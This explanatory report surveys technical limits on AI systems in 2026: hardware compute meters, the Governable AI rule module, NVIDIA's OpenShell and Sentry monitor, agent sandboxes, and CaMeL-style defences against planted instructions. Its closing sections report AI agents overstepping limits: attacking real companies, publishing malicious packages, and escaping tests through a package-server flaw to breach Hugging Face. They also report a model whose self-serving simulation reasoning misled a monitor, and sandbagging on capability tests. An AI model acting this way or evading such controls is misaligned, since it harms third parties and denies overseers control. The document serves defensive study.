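A quota of 10^22 operations per chip would not enforce a cap of 10^26 operations in total, because it would limit the total only for a developer with 10,000 chips or fewer. A developer with 20,000 chips would reach the cap in about 145 days, when each chip had used only half its quota.

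Separate totals for groups of chips don't work either. If the developer splits the 10,000 chips into two halves that report separately, each half reports 5 × 10^25 operations on day 289, which is half the permitted amount. Neither half reaches 10^26 until about day 579. If both have been training the same model, it has by then received twice the permitted amount.

The meter therefore has to combine measurements from the devices. In the flexHEG design, guarantee processors can verify one another's identity and exchange encrypted information. They can then produce a single signed statement, for example that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or how the training worked.

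They also have to determine which chips are working on the same model. Two groups of chips that keep exchanging results are training one model and should share an allowance, while groups training unrelated models should each have their own. A guarantee processor is well placed to detect such exchanges because it can monitor the data leaving its chip. The developer might also stop a run at 9 × 10^25 operations, save the model, and continue a year later on other chips, so the count has to stay attached to the saved model. FlexHEG devices could do this by encrypting the model before it leaves, so that only other approved devices can decrypt it and continue the count.

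Petrie and colleagues suggest a maximum cluster size as a simpler rule for small-scale users. A cluster of 100 of these chips would take about 79 years to reach the cap. The rule doesn't require counting operations, but it assumes that nobody transfers partial results between clusters.

Chips without a guarantee processor create another gap. If 2,000 of the 10,000 chips lacked one, the meter would show only 8 × 10^25 operations when the model reached the cap. To close this gap, either chips with the processor have to be designed not to work with chips that lack it, or someone has to account for every chip that leaves the factory.

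Even an accurate meter measures only how much computing a training run uses, not how dangerous the resulting model is. If researchers found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the operations, the cap would permit a model that used to need 10^27 operations. Updateable rules would let the treaty's members lower the limit in response. Petrie and colleagues also describe a more direct rule, under which the chips would test a model's abilities during training and stop the training if the model exceeded a threshold. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

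### What the "Governable AI" proof assumes

Wang and colleagues use some of the same tools to control an AI's actions instead of its training. They claim that their framework, Governable AI, provides provable safety against an infinitely intelligent and hostile AI.

In the main example, an AI drives a car from its own computer, and a separate controller operates the steering, motor and brakes. The AI can send commands only to a *rule enforcement module* on the controller. This module checks each command against a set of rules and passes on either the command or a safe replacement. If the AI commands too sharp a turn at the current speed, the car makes the sharpest turn the rules allow.

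Most of the design protects the module and its rules from alteration. People sign both on offline terminals, which can stay switched off between uses. The signing keys never leave a chip in a USB device that the signer holds, and a rule change can require signatures from several people. The controller loads only software with a valid signature and contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard chip for the start-up measurement that attestation uses.

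Wang and colleagues then present a formal proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a set of rules under which the module turns any command, in any situation, into an acceptable one.
2. Nobody can forge a signature, so the controller runs only the genuine module with the genuine rules.
3. Therefore, every command that reaches the car's controls is acceptable.

The first premise, that adequate rules exist, contains nearly all the safety. Cryptography contributes only the second.

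Wang and colleagues expect transport specialists to write the rules for cars and a public body, such as a traffic agency, to approve them. They treat the completeness of the rules as outside the scope of their paper, and say the rules need to cover only current and near-future risks because people can update them. That is reasonable for an AI that makes mistakes, but an infinitely intelligent and hostile AI would find the gaps in the rules before people could update them.

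The premise also requires an acceptable command in *every* situation, and there may be none for a car that is already sliding towards a wall. Even if every command is acceptable by itself, the sequence may not be. The module checks each command against the car's current state, so an AI could obey every rule about speed and steering while taking its passengers to the wrong city.

The second premise has a weakness that better rules would not fix. Wang and colleagues argue that the AI cannot compromise the controller's operating system because the TPM verifies the system as it starts. But their prototype uses Linux, and a signed copy of Linux can contain a flaw that an attacker exploits after startup, as in the rented server example. They define the AI as knowing every vulnerability in every component, so their claim holds only if there are no flaws to exploit. They suggest building the module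 from existing rule engines such as NASA's CLIPS, partly because these have been reliable for years. This is good evidence of reliability in ordinary use, but not of security against such an AI. A formally verified kernel like seL4 and a formally verified rule module would make the claim much stronger.

The cryptographic assumptions are safer. Wang and colleagues list RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 as signature methods. All three depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently on an ordinary computer, although nobody has proved that this is impossible. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems. Cryptographers have developed replacements that are meant to resist quantum computers, and the framework could adopt them without other changes.

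The platform can check only the effects that pass through it. In the car, all of the AI's effects plausibly do, because the AI has no other connection to the controls and Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks. This is much less plausible for an AI that writes emails or advises a manager, because it acts through people, and no rule engine checks what they do after reading its messages. The framework therefore suits an AI with a narrow job and a few well-defined outputs.

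Wang and colleagues tested the module on a route-planning task with GPT-4o-mini, a small model. Without the module, the model succeeded in 90% of attempts on 3 × 3 maps, 70% on 5 × 5 maps and 10% on 7 × 7 maps. With the module, which rejected illegal moves and made the model try again, it succeeded every time. In other tests, the controller refused to load a module or a rule file that someone had altered, and it blocked another program from reaching the car's simulated controls. The tests show that the basic functions work, but they can't support the claim about infinite intelligence, because GPT-4o-mini is a weak planner and in the main experiment the module mostly corrected its mistakes.

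### OpenShell and Sentry

On 28 September 2026, the chip manufacturer NVIDIA released a commercial design that similarly separates an AI from its monitor. Its Open Agent Safety Platform combines OpenShell, a software boundary around each agent, with Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate processor. NVIDIA (2026) compares the platform to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page in a sandbox instead of relying on web developers to behave well.

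OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox on the server's CPU. The operator specifies which files, networks, tools, processes and passwords the agent may use, and OpenShell enforces these limits while the agent works. The limits can be fine-grained. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may read from an online service but not write to it. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a setup in which a proxy handles passwords so they never enter the agent's process.

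NVIDIA tested OpenShell with agents that tried to get permission to write to a protected code repository. According to Biometric Update, the test consisted of ten 30-minute and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

This is a good argument for backing up an AI reviewer with a fixed check. But the vendor ran the test itself, and it lasted only nine hours in total. The reviewer made only one such error, which is little evidence of how often the fixed check would miss one.

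Sentry is designed for cases where an agent escapes from OpenShell and takes over the server. It runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a separate processor for network traffic. The agent's software runs on the server, but the AI model that makes its decisions runs elsewhere, and in NVIDIA's design all traffic between them passes through BlueField-4. In a later post, NVIDIA (2026) explains that Sentry inspects this traffic and examines the memory of the agent's environment from outside. It therefore doesn't rely on the agent to report its own behaviour or on the server's software being intact.

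NVIDIA says that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. That is far faster than a human supervisor could act, but it may be too slow to keep a secret. A 10-gigabit network connection can carry more than a megabyte in one millisecond, and a password is a few dozen bytes. To protect passwords, Sentry or OpenShell has to block the request before it leaves. Quarantine is better suited to stopping an attack that takes many steps, because an agent without its model can't decide what to do next.

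By Anderson's standards, Sentry does well on protection from tampering, since an agent that controls the server still doesn't control the DPU. Sentry sits on the path to the model, so the agent cannot make a new decision without going through it. But a script that the agent has already started can keep running inside the server without calling the model, so Sentry has to detect it in some other way. Sentry does worst on size, because NVIDIA built its gateway on Envoy, a general-purpose network proxy that is far too large for people to analyse completely.

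Some of the monitoring also relies on judgement. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") reports that specialised AI models can help detect behaviour the operator did not intend. The article treats it as an open question whether Sentry can reliably catch everything, and notes that the outcome depends on how operators configure their policies. It also notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. The separation therefore offers less than the diagram suggests to a customer who does not trust NVIDIA's engineering.

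Sentry and flexHEG both put a monitor on separate hardware next to an AI's main processor, but they protect different people. Sentry serves the operator. Because the operator writes the policy and can change it, a government could not use Sentry as it stands to verify a treaty. FlexHEG is meant to reassure outsiders who do not trust the operator, so it needs a tamper-proof enclosure, a design that rivals can inspect, and rules that the owner may be unable to change alone.

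In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* quotes Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president: "From what we know, this new security platform could have stopped the breach." ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* has a fuller version of the quotation, which adds that frontier laboratories would have needed to be using the platform for their evaluations early on.

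This is the vendor's judgement of a past event, not the result of an independent test. It is broadly plausible, since the agents got out through a network boundary and both parts of the platform restrict network access. Whether the platform would have worked depends on the policy the laboratory had written and on whether the agents could also have found a flaw in OpenShell. It would be more convincing to run a comparable evaluation behind the platform, with outsiders choosing the agents and examining the results.

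### Products and proposals in late 2026

Mechanisms for checking or isolating software on one machine are mostly available, but those that would let rivals verify each other's AI work are still largely designs. *Confidential computing* falls between the two. It encrypts data while a processor uses it and provides attestation, so customers can keep secrets from the owner of a server they rent.

| Mechanism | Status |
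|---|---|
| Start-up checks with a TPM | In common products, including Windows BitLocker |
| Confidential computing | In products for central processors and AI chips |
| OpenShell | Available as open-source software |
| Sentry | Part of a design that NVIDIA describes as available; requires supported hardware |
| Governable AI | Small prototype |
| FlexHEG's guarantee processor and enclosure | Proposed designs, as of April 2025 |
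| Compute meter that combines many chips | Proposed design, as of April 2025 |

When NVIDIA introduced Sentry in September, Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reported that the platform's software was available but described Sentry as part of a reference design, a plan that other companies can build from. In October NVIDIA announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which builds on the OpenShell software and includes Sentry. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's statement that the architecture is available now. Companies can therefore start building such a system, but its availability isn't evidence of how well Sentry performs in daily use.

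Confidential computing for agents is also at an early stage in some products. Red Hat, a business software company, offers containers protected by NVIDIA's confidential computing as a "technology preview", meaning that customers can try the feature before Red Hat fully supports it.

The more ambitious designs would have to build on these foundations. Petrie and Aarne report that in 2025 the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on software that uses attestation to credibly record how a developer trained a model. Such a record could support a claim about past training but could not stop a future run. Tegmark and Omohundro's provably compliant hardware, which would refuse to run any program without a proof, remains a proposal.

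The most important feature that a compute cap still lacked in 2025 was protection that extends across many chips. One chip at the speed in the example would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations, so any run that reaches the cap has to use thousands of chips at once. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, although NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would.

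## How does the software around an agent limit what it can do?

Most of the limits on today's agents come from the scaffold and the operating system beneath it, which form a software boundary around the agent. NVIDIA's Sentry is a second line of defence behind that boundary.

The coding assistant that was fixing billing software can show how these limits work. Suppose it traces the fault to an outdated code library. The new version is on the company's private library server, which requires a password. The model produces text that names a tool for installing libraries and gives the library, the version and the destination folder. Before the library arrives, the request passes six points where software can refuse it:

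1. **Tool list.** The scaffold looks for the named tool among those the operator has supplied. A request to delete a server ends here if no such tool exists. Operators can also supply weaker tools. Anthropic notes that an agent that can only read a database is suitable for far wider use than one that can change it.
2. **Argument check.** The scaffold compares the details with its rules, for example that the folder lies inside the project. It has to work out the folder's real location first, because a path can contain a link that leads elsewhere. Narrow tools are easy to check in this way. A tool that runs any command is much harder, since one line of text can start a program that does almost anything. Some scaffolds ask the user at this point, although users soon stop reading the requests carefully.
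3. **Sandbox.** The installer starts as an ordinary program. If it tries to write outside the project folder, the operating system refuses, even though the scaffold approved the call.
4. **Credential store.** The library server wants a password. In the safest arrangement, a program outside the sandbox holds the password and adds it to the request on its way out, so the installer never has it. The store can refuse if this session has no right to use that server.
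5. **Network proxy.** The proxy checks where the request is going. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, it also requires requests to Anthropic's own service to carry the session's token, because one approved address can serve many people's accounts.
6. **Log.** The log records the call and its result. It usually refuses nothing, though an operator can require a log entry before a call takes effect.

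The result then returns to the model as new text. In Claude Code and Cowork, a small classifier can check it for planted instructions before the model reads it. Anthropic prefers to check results as they arrive because a log is little help afterwards. If a planted instruction has led the agent to send data out through a permitted call, the log shows a successful, authorised request.

Many setups don't use a credential store and instead leave passwords in a file or an environment variable, a setting that every program in the session inherits. *Secure agent setup*, the security guide for the open-source project Apache Magpie, warns that an agent may read a password file without being asked, "to save you a step".

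The new library might also come with a script that opens files or network connections. These actions don't appear in the tool call, so the tool list and the argument check miss them. Only the sandbox and the proxy can intercept what the script does, so only they can meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked.

### What a sandbox shares with its host

How much the sandbox can withstand depends on what it shares with its host, the computer it runs on.

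In a *container*, the agent's programs run directly on the host's kernel, which restricts the files, processes and network connections they can access. A flaw in any part of the kernel that the programs can call may let them bypass these restrictions.

Some containers have a second kernel. The best-known example, gVisor, runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's requests itself. The container still relies on the host's kernel, but its programs can reach much less of it.

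A *virtual machine* has its own complete kernel. It and the host share the physical hardware and the *hypervisor*, the software that divides the hardware between machines. An agent that took full control of its own kernel would still need a flaw in the hypervisor, the simulated devices or the processor to get out of the virtual machine. The DARPA quadcopter was set up similarly, with Linux confined to one partition on top of seL4.

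*Agent Code Sandbox Design*, a guide on a developer's site, recommends at least gVisor for model-written code, and small, fast-starting virtual machines where security matters more. This is one developer's advice, not a measured result, but it follows from what each type of sandbox shares with the host. A plain container puts the host's entire kernel into the trusted computing base, which was also Tether's weak point. A virtual machine replaces the kernel with a hypervisor, which is usually much smaller.

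No type of isolation protects what the operator deliberately shares with the agent. If the sandbox contains a cloud password and has an open network connection, the agent can send the password out, even if the sandbox is the best virtual machine available.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products.

| Product | Isolation | What the agent's code can reach | Where the user's credentials sit |
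|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files that last for one session | On the user's computer, where none of this code runs |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the developer's machine | Reads files on the machine, writes in the project folder; no network by default | On the same machine, so the sandbox has to block the files that hold them |
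| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder the user has chosen, a settings folder and approved network addresses | In the host's password store; the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session |

With claude.ai, the computers at risk are Anthropic's own. The design has to protect them and isolate customers from one another. The engineers say their work before launch was mostly conventional security, such as configuring the network and controlling access between internal services.

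Claude Code has to work on the developer's machine to be useful. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command, so some commands can run outside it. Anthropic accepts this because a developer can usually read a command and judge it, but it means the sandbox's protection depends on the developer's judgement.

Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to do that, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that is always on. In the first version, no component could grant an exception. Users can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write with deletion blocked. Six mechanisms isolate the virtual machine, and two of them operate outside its kernel, so they would still work if an agent took over the kernel.

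The first version also ran the scaffold inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the scaffold outside and kept only code execution inside. The company says this had minimal impact on security. That is fair for the code Claude writes, which still faces the same limits on files and network. But Anthropic also moved out the local add-on programs that give the agent extra tools, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the host. The virtual machine does not confine them. Administrators decide which add-ons to enable, and choosing carelessly creates a security risk that the rest of the design doesn't address.

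Strong isolation also makes an agent harder for its owner to monitor. A company's security software normally monitors the programs on each computer, but it can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### OpenAI's separation of control and execution

OpenAI adopted a similar division in its toolkit for building agents in April 2026. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced an update that separates the "harness" (the scaffold) from the "compute" (the sandbox where code written by the model runs). OpenAI advises developers to assume that attackers will try to plant instructions and steal data. Separating the harness from the compute helps to keep passwords away from code the model writes.

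The separation also makes sandboxes disposable. The agent's progress is stored elsewhere, so if a container fails, the toolkit can restore the work in a new one from the last checkpoint. An operator can also discard a sandbox they distrust, but a planted instruction may survive in the saved state. Anthropic warns of this danger for anything that persists between sessions, since the agent reloads it at every start.

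OpenAI's sample program compares two years of company accounts. It instructs the model to use only the files in one folder, and a separate list, the manifest, determines which files go into the workspace. The model may ignore the instruction, but it can't read accounts that aren't in the workspace as long as the sandbox keeps it out of the rest of the computer. How well the sandbox does this depends on which one the developer chooses. The toolkit supports seven outside sandbox providers and also lets developers bring their own.

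Even when the scaffold is perfectly separated from the sandbox, it still holds the passwords and carries out the model's requests. If the operator has supplied a tool for sending email, the model can send a harmful email through the scaffold without using the sandbox.

### From cooperative to structural enforcement

"Sandboxed" can describe a boundary that a program has no way to cross or a setting that it is free to ignore. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project that has scored 26 products, grades this difference from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, gives examples for most of the grades. For a rule about network access, they come out roughly as follows:

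- **0:** There is no rule.
- **1, cooperative:** A setting asks programs to send their traffic through a proxy, and a program can ignore it.
- **2, enforced by software:** A program can't avoid the check from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- **3, enforced by the kernel:** Once the restriction is in place, the program can't undo it.
- **4, structural:** The sandbox has no network device, so there is nothing to block.

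The taxonomy applies this scale to each of seven layers. These are its scores for three products. A dash means the product has nothing at that layer.

| Layer | E2B (cloud sandbox) | Claude Code | nono (local tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the host | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on memory and processing | 4 | – | – |
| Files | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Network | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Destructive actions | – | 2 | 3 |
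| Logs | 1 | 2 | 3 |

According to TechRadar, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if a tool scores at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials. Of E2B, Claude Code and nono, E2B has the strongest isolation, but it fails this test because its agents can read passwords stored in environment variables. Claude Code also fails on credentials, and nono passes.

The taxonomy recommends combining products and gives the combination the higher score at each layer, so Claude Code with nono gets a 3 for credentials. That score is right only in the best case, because credentials are protected only if every route to them is closed. If the developer leaves a second copy of a password in an environment variable, the agent can still read the password, but the combination still scores 3.

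The Coder executive likes the scale but says the taxonomy has no layer for responding after containment fails, such as by cancelling stolen passwords, and that its score for logs leaves out how long an alarm takes to reach a person. He also points out that nearly all the scores come from product documentation. Users can test the claims by running the project's program inside a real sandbox. Until more people do so, the scores are better for finding weak layers than for ranking products.

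### Boundaries and classifiers

The taxonomy leaves out the model. Anthropic's model layer includes training, standing instructions and *classifiers*, which are models that judge whether a text or an action looks harmful. These affect how likely a bad action is, but none makes one impossible.

The success rate of planted instructions against Claude Opus 4.7 could rise from about 0.1% on a single attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker who plants text on a popular website gets a new attempt whenever an agent reads the page.

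A different classifier decides which of Claude Code's commands can run without the user's approval. Anthropic reports that the classifier catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because about 17% of overeager actions still go ahead, Anthropic treats the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for it.

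A working network block stops every forbidden request, no matter how many times the agent tries. But a mistake in the rule or its code lets every matching request through until someone notices. Blocks like this also don't distinguish good uses of a permission from bad ones. For example, the coding assistant has to be able to edit the billing software, so the sandbox will let it introduce an error that overcharges every customer. A classifier that reads the change might catch the error.

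### Separating instructions from data

Planted instructions do the most damage through permissions the agent needs anyway. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an agent influenced by an attacker can put sensitive data in a plausible message. The message breaks no rule about files or destinations. To block it, the software has to check where the contents came from and why the agent is sending them.

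CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tracks this information. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on a suggestion by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism and give a small example, in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a team's chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

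1. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them without passing them to the planner.
3. The second model, the reader, receives the messages and has to return an email address. It has no tools.
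4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything the program derives from the address inherits these labels.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose an attacker posts an instruction in the channel telling the agent to send out the company's payroll. The planner never receives the instruction, and the program has no line that opens the payroll. The reader receives the instruction but can only return an address.

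The attacker may still get the reader to return the wrong address. The program then takes the planned step with that address, and only the policy in step 5 can stop it, for example by refusing any recipient whose address comes from an untrusted source. That policy would also block the same task when there is no attack, so the operator might have the system ask the user instead of refusing.

A text's labels depend on the sources it draws on. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that draws on two documents. If A, B and C may read the first document and B, C and D may read the second, only B and C may read the text. A text that draws on both trusted and untrusted sources counts as untrusted.

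CaMeL assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. It would not have helped in Anthropic's drill, where a colleague typed in the attacker's instructions himself, because the planner would have turned them into a program. It also doesn't protect against a planner that works against its limits, since the planner writes the program. CaMeL's policies would still apply in both cases, but a sandbox without passwords protects more dependably.

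### The cost of planning in advance

CaMeL makes an agent less capable because its planner has to anticipate every step, whereas an ordinary agent looks at each result before it chooses the next step. Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks.

The loss in task completion appears to be smaller with better models. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegated work to four specialists (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Five models is a small sample, and a 13-point loss is still large for a commercial product.

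Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. When a result showed that the task needed another step, the program could only follow branches that the planner had already written. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as if the dates matched.

Even with better planning, an agent can't do some tasks without taking instructions from untrusted text. If a user asks it to do everything on a list that arrived by email, for example, the steps are in the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents must therefore be able to revise their plans, but acknowledges that this lets untrusted data influence those plans.

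FIDES, a related design, compromises by letting its planner open a stored text but treating everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted. Any later action with consequences needs a person's approval. Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, PRUDENTIA, that tells the planner the rules so it can avoid opening texts unnecessarily. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a text. If one email contains ten jobs, the user vouches for the email once instead of approving ten actions. On AgentDojo, with the older model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues did not test CaMeL.

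They also object to how researchers usually measure the usefulness an agent loses when it is protected. Earlier studies compared the number of tasks that a protected agent finished with no approvals to the number finished by an unprotected agent that, in effect, had unlimited approvals. But commercial agents often have to ask before any action with consequences. Under that rule, an unprotected agent finished only 24.3% of the tasks without approval, less than half as many as an agent protected by FIDES. By this measure, the protection makes an agent more useful. The argument is sound where a person would otherwise approve each step, but it is weaker for a company that would otherwise let its agents run unchecked.

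The clearest gain over a CaMeL-style design comes from agents that operate a computer through its screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which merges five candidate plans into one program with alternative routes and fallbacks. COBRA completed 36 of 86 tasks (42%), while an earlier two-model design completed 22 of them. The planner still never receives what is on the screen. COBRA's success rate remains low, and the comparison covers only one type of agent.

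CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, addresses a different problem, the late detection of rule violations. Suppose a rule forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without the incident team's approval, and the planner omits the approval request. CaMeL detects this at the last step, after all the earlier ones have run. CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite model and checks every path through it before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it returns the offending path to the planner, which can add the missing step. The model allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

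*Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by the security company Sophos, reported that no mainstream agent scaffold had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern when the article was written. Developers who adopt only part of CaMeL's design should test whether it still stops attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, found that attacks succeeded about as often with a simplified CaMeL-style check on shell commands as without it, though this result applies only to that adaptation.

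### Instructions that pass between agents

Many products now divide a task among several agents, and this breaks CaMeL's guarantee even if every agent uses CaMeL. Each agent treats its instructions as coming from a trustworthy user. When one agent delegates to another, it takes the user's place, and the instructions it passes on may include text from an untrusted source. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that agents might trust one another's output too readily. Peters-Gill and colleagues later demonstrated the failure with three agents, each protected separately.

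They also proved that this extends beyond their example. If a system has at least two agents and one tool with untrusted output, and the agents can freely use results in the instructions they pass on, some request will let untrusted data change the system's plan.

Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering it. The other carries data with its labels, and the receiving planner never reads it. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and in none with multi-CaMeL. The second channel reduced task completion on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points.

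These averages are not very informative about the newest models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 planted instructions with no protection, so protection could not improve its score on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt to the model might do better.

The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how information moves through agents, concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for agents that write arbitrary programs. When untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs, CaMeL's interpreter can leave a "trusted" label on a value that depends on that data. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter and has the same gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that their protocol is secure if the interpreter enforces it, but the current code does not always enforce it.

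## Have these limits held against capable models?

Researchers found the gap in multi-CaMeL by studying its design, but other gaps became known in 2026 because AI agents had exploited them. Agents running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems, and one tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code. The table sorts the main cases by the assumption that failed.

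| Boundary | Case | Assumption that failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Anthropic's tests at an outside partner | The test machines had no internet connection | Anthropic searched old records, months after the earliest incident |
| Broken | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | The one service the agents could reach had no serious flaws | An alert 11 days after the agents got out |
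| Intact but insufficient | Claude Cowork | Traffic to an approved address is harmless | An outside party reported it |
| Intact but insufficient | Anthropic's February drill | Whoever types an instruction wants its result | Anthropic's own security test |
| Deliberately open | Tests at the UK AI Security Institute | Agents would use the internet only to download tools | An alert within about three days |

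### A sealed test with an open connection

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. A common test is a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. Developers often switch off some of the model's safeguards for these tests so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The test environment then has to be isolated well enough to make up for the missing safeguards.

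After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped such an environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs, all in environments that one outside partner, Irregular, had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

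In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials to get further in. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

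The models had no boundary to defeat. A sandbox with no network device, the top grade in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, would have prevented all three incidents. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began might also have prevented them, and Anthropic lists this among the precautions it and Irregular could have taken.

Anthropic reported in September that its first search for incidents had missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious. The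 January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything either.

Irregular's error also affected Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which reports that its models reached the internet from Irregular's environment and that one exploited a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain. That is a fair description, because both companies relied on the same partner's isolation and it failed for both.

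In ordinary products, boundaries can also be missing or take effect too late. GitLab, which sells software for managing code, runs agents in a sandbox, but if the sandbox can't start, the job by default runs without it and only logs a warning. Administrators can now make such jobs fail instead. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had said whether they trusted the project. A system that met Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked would have neither problem.

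In July, Anthropic described the incidents at Irregular as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew that view in September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. It kept attacking when the evidence pointed more clearly to the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the model's reasoning biased and its behaviour reckless, but maintains that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. Both claims can be true, since the open connection made the attacks possible and the models' tendencies determined how they used it.

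In the reassessment, Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. A monitor that accepts the model's account as evidence is not fully external, even if it runs on a separate machine.

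### A way out through the package service

Agents in OpenAI's environment were not supposed to contact the internet freely, but many needed to install software packages, so they could reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a product for storing and distributing packages. This made Artifactory part of the trusted computing base, and the isolation would hold only as long as no agent found a serious flaw in Artifactory.

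According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a hacking evaluation exploited such a flaw from 8 July 2026 and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert, about the agents' activity inside its systems, came on 19 July, 11 days after they got out. OpenAI connected that activity to the Hugging Face incident the next day.

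Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The technical report gives the dates:

- **By 26 May:** Agents in training used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access at around the same time.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and advised that it didn't have to stop.
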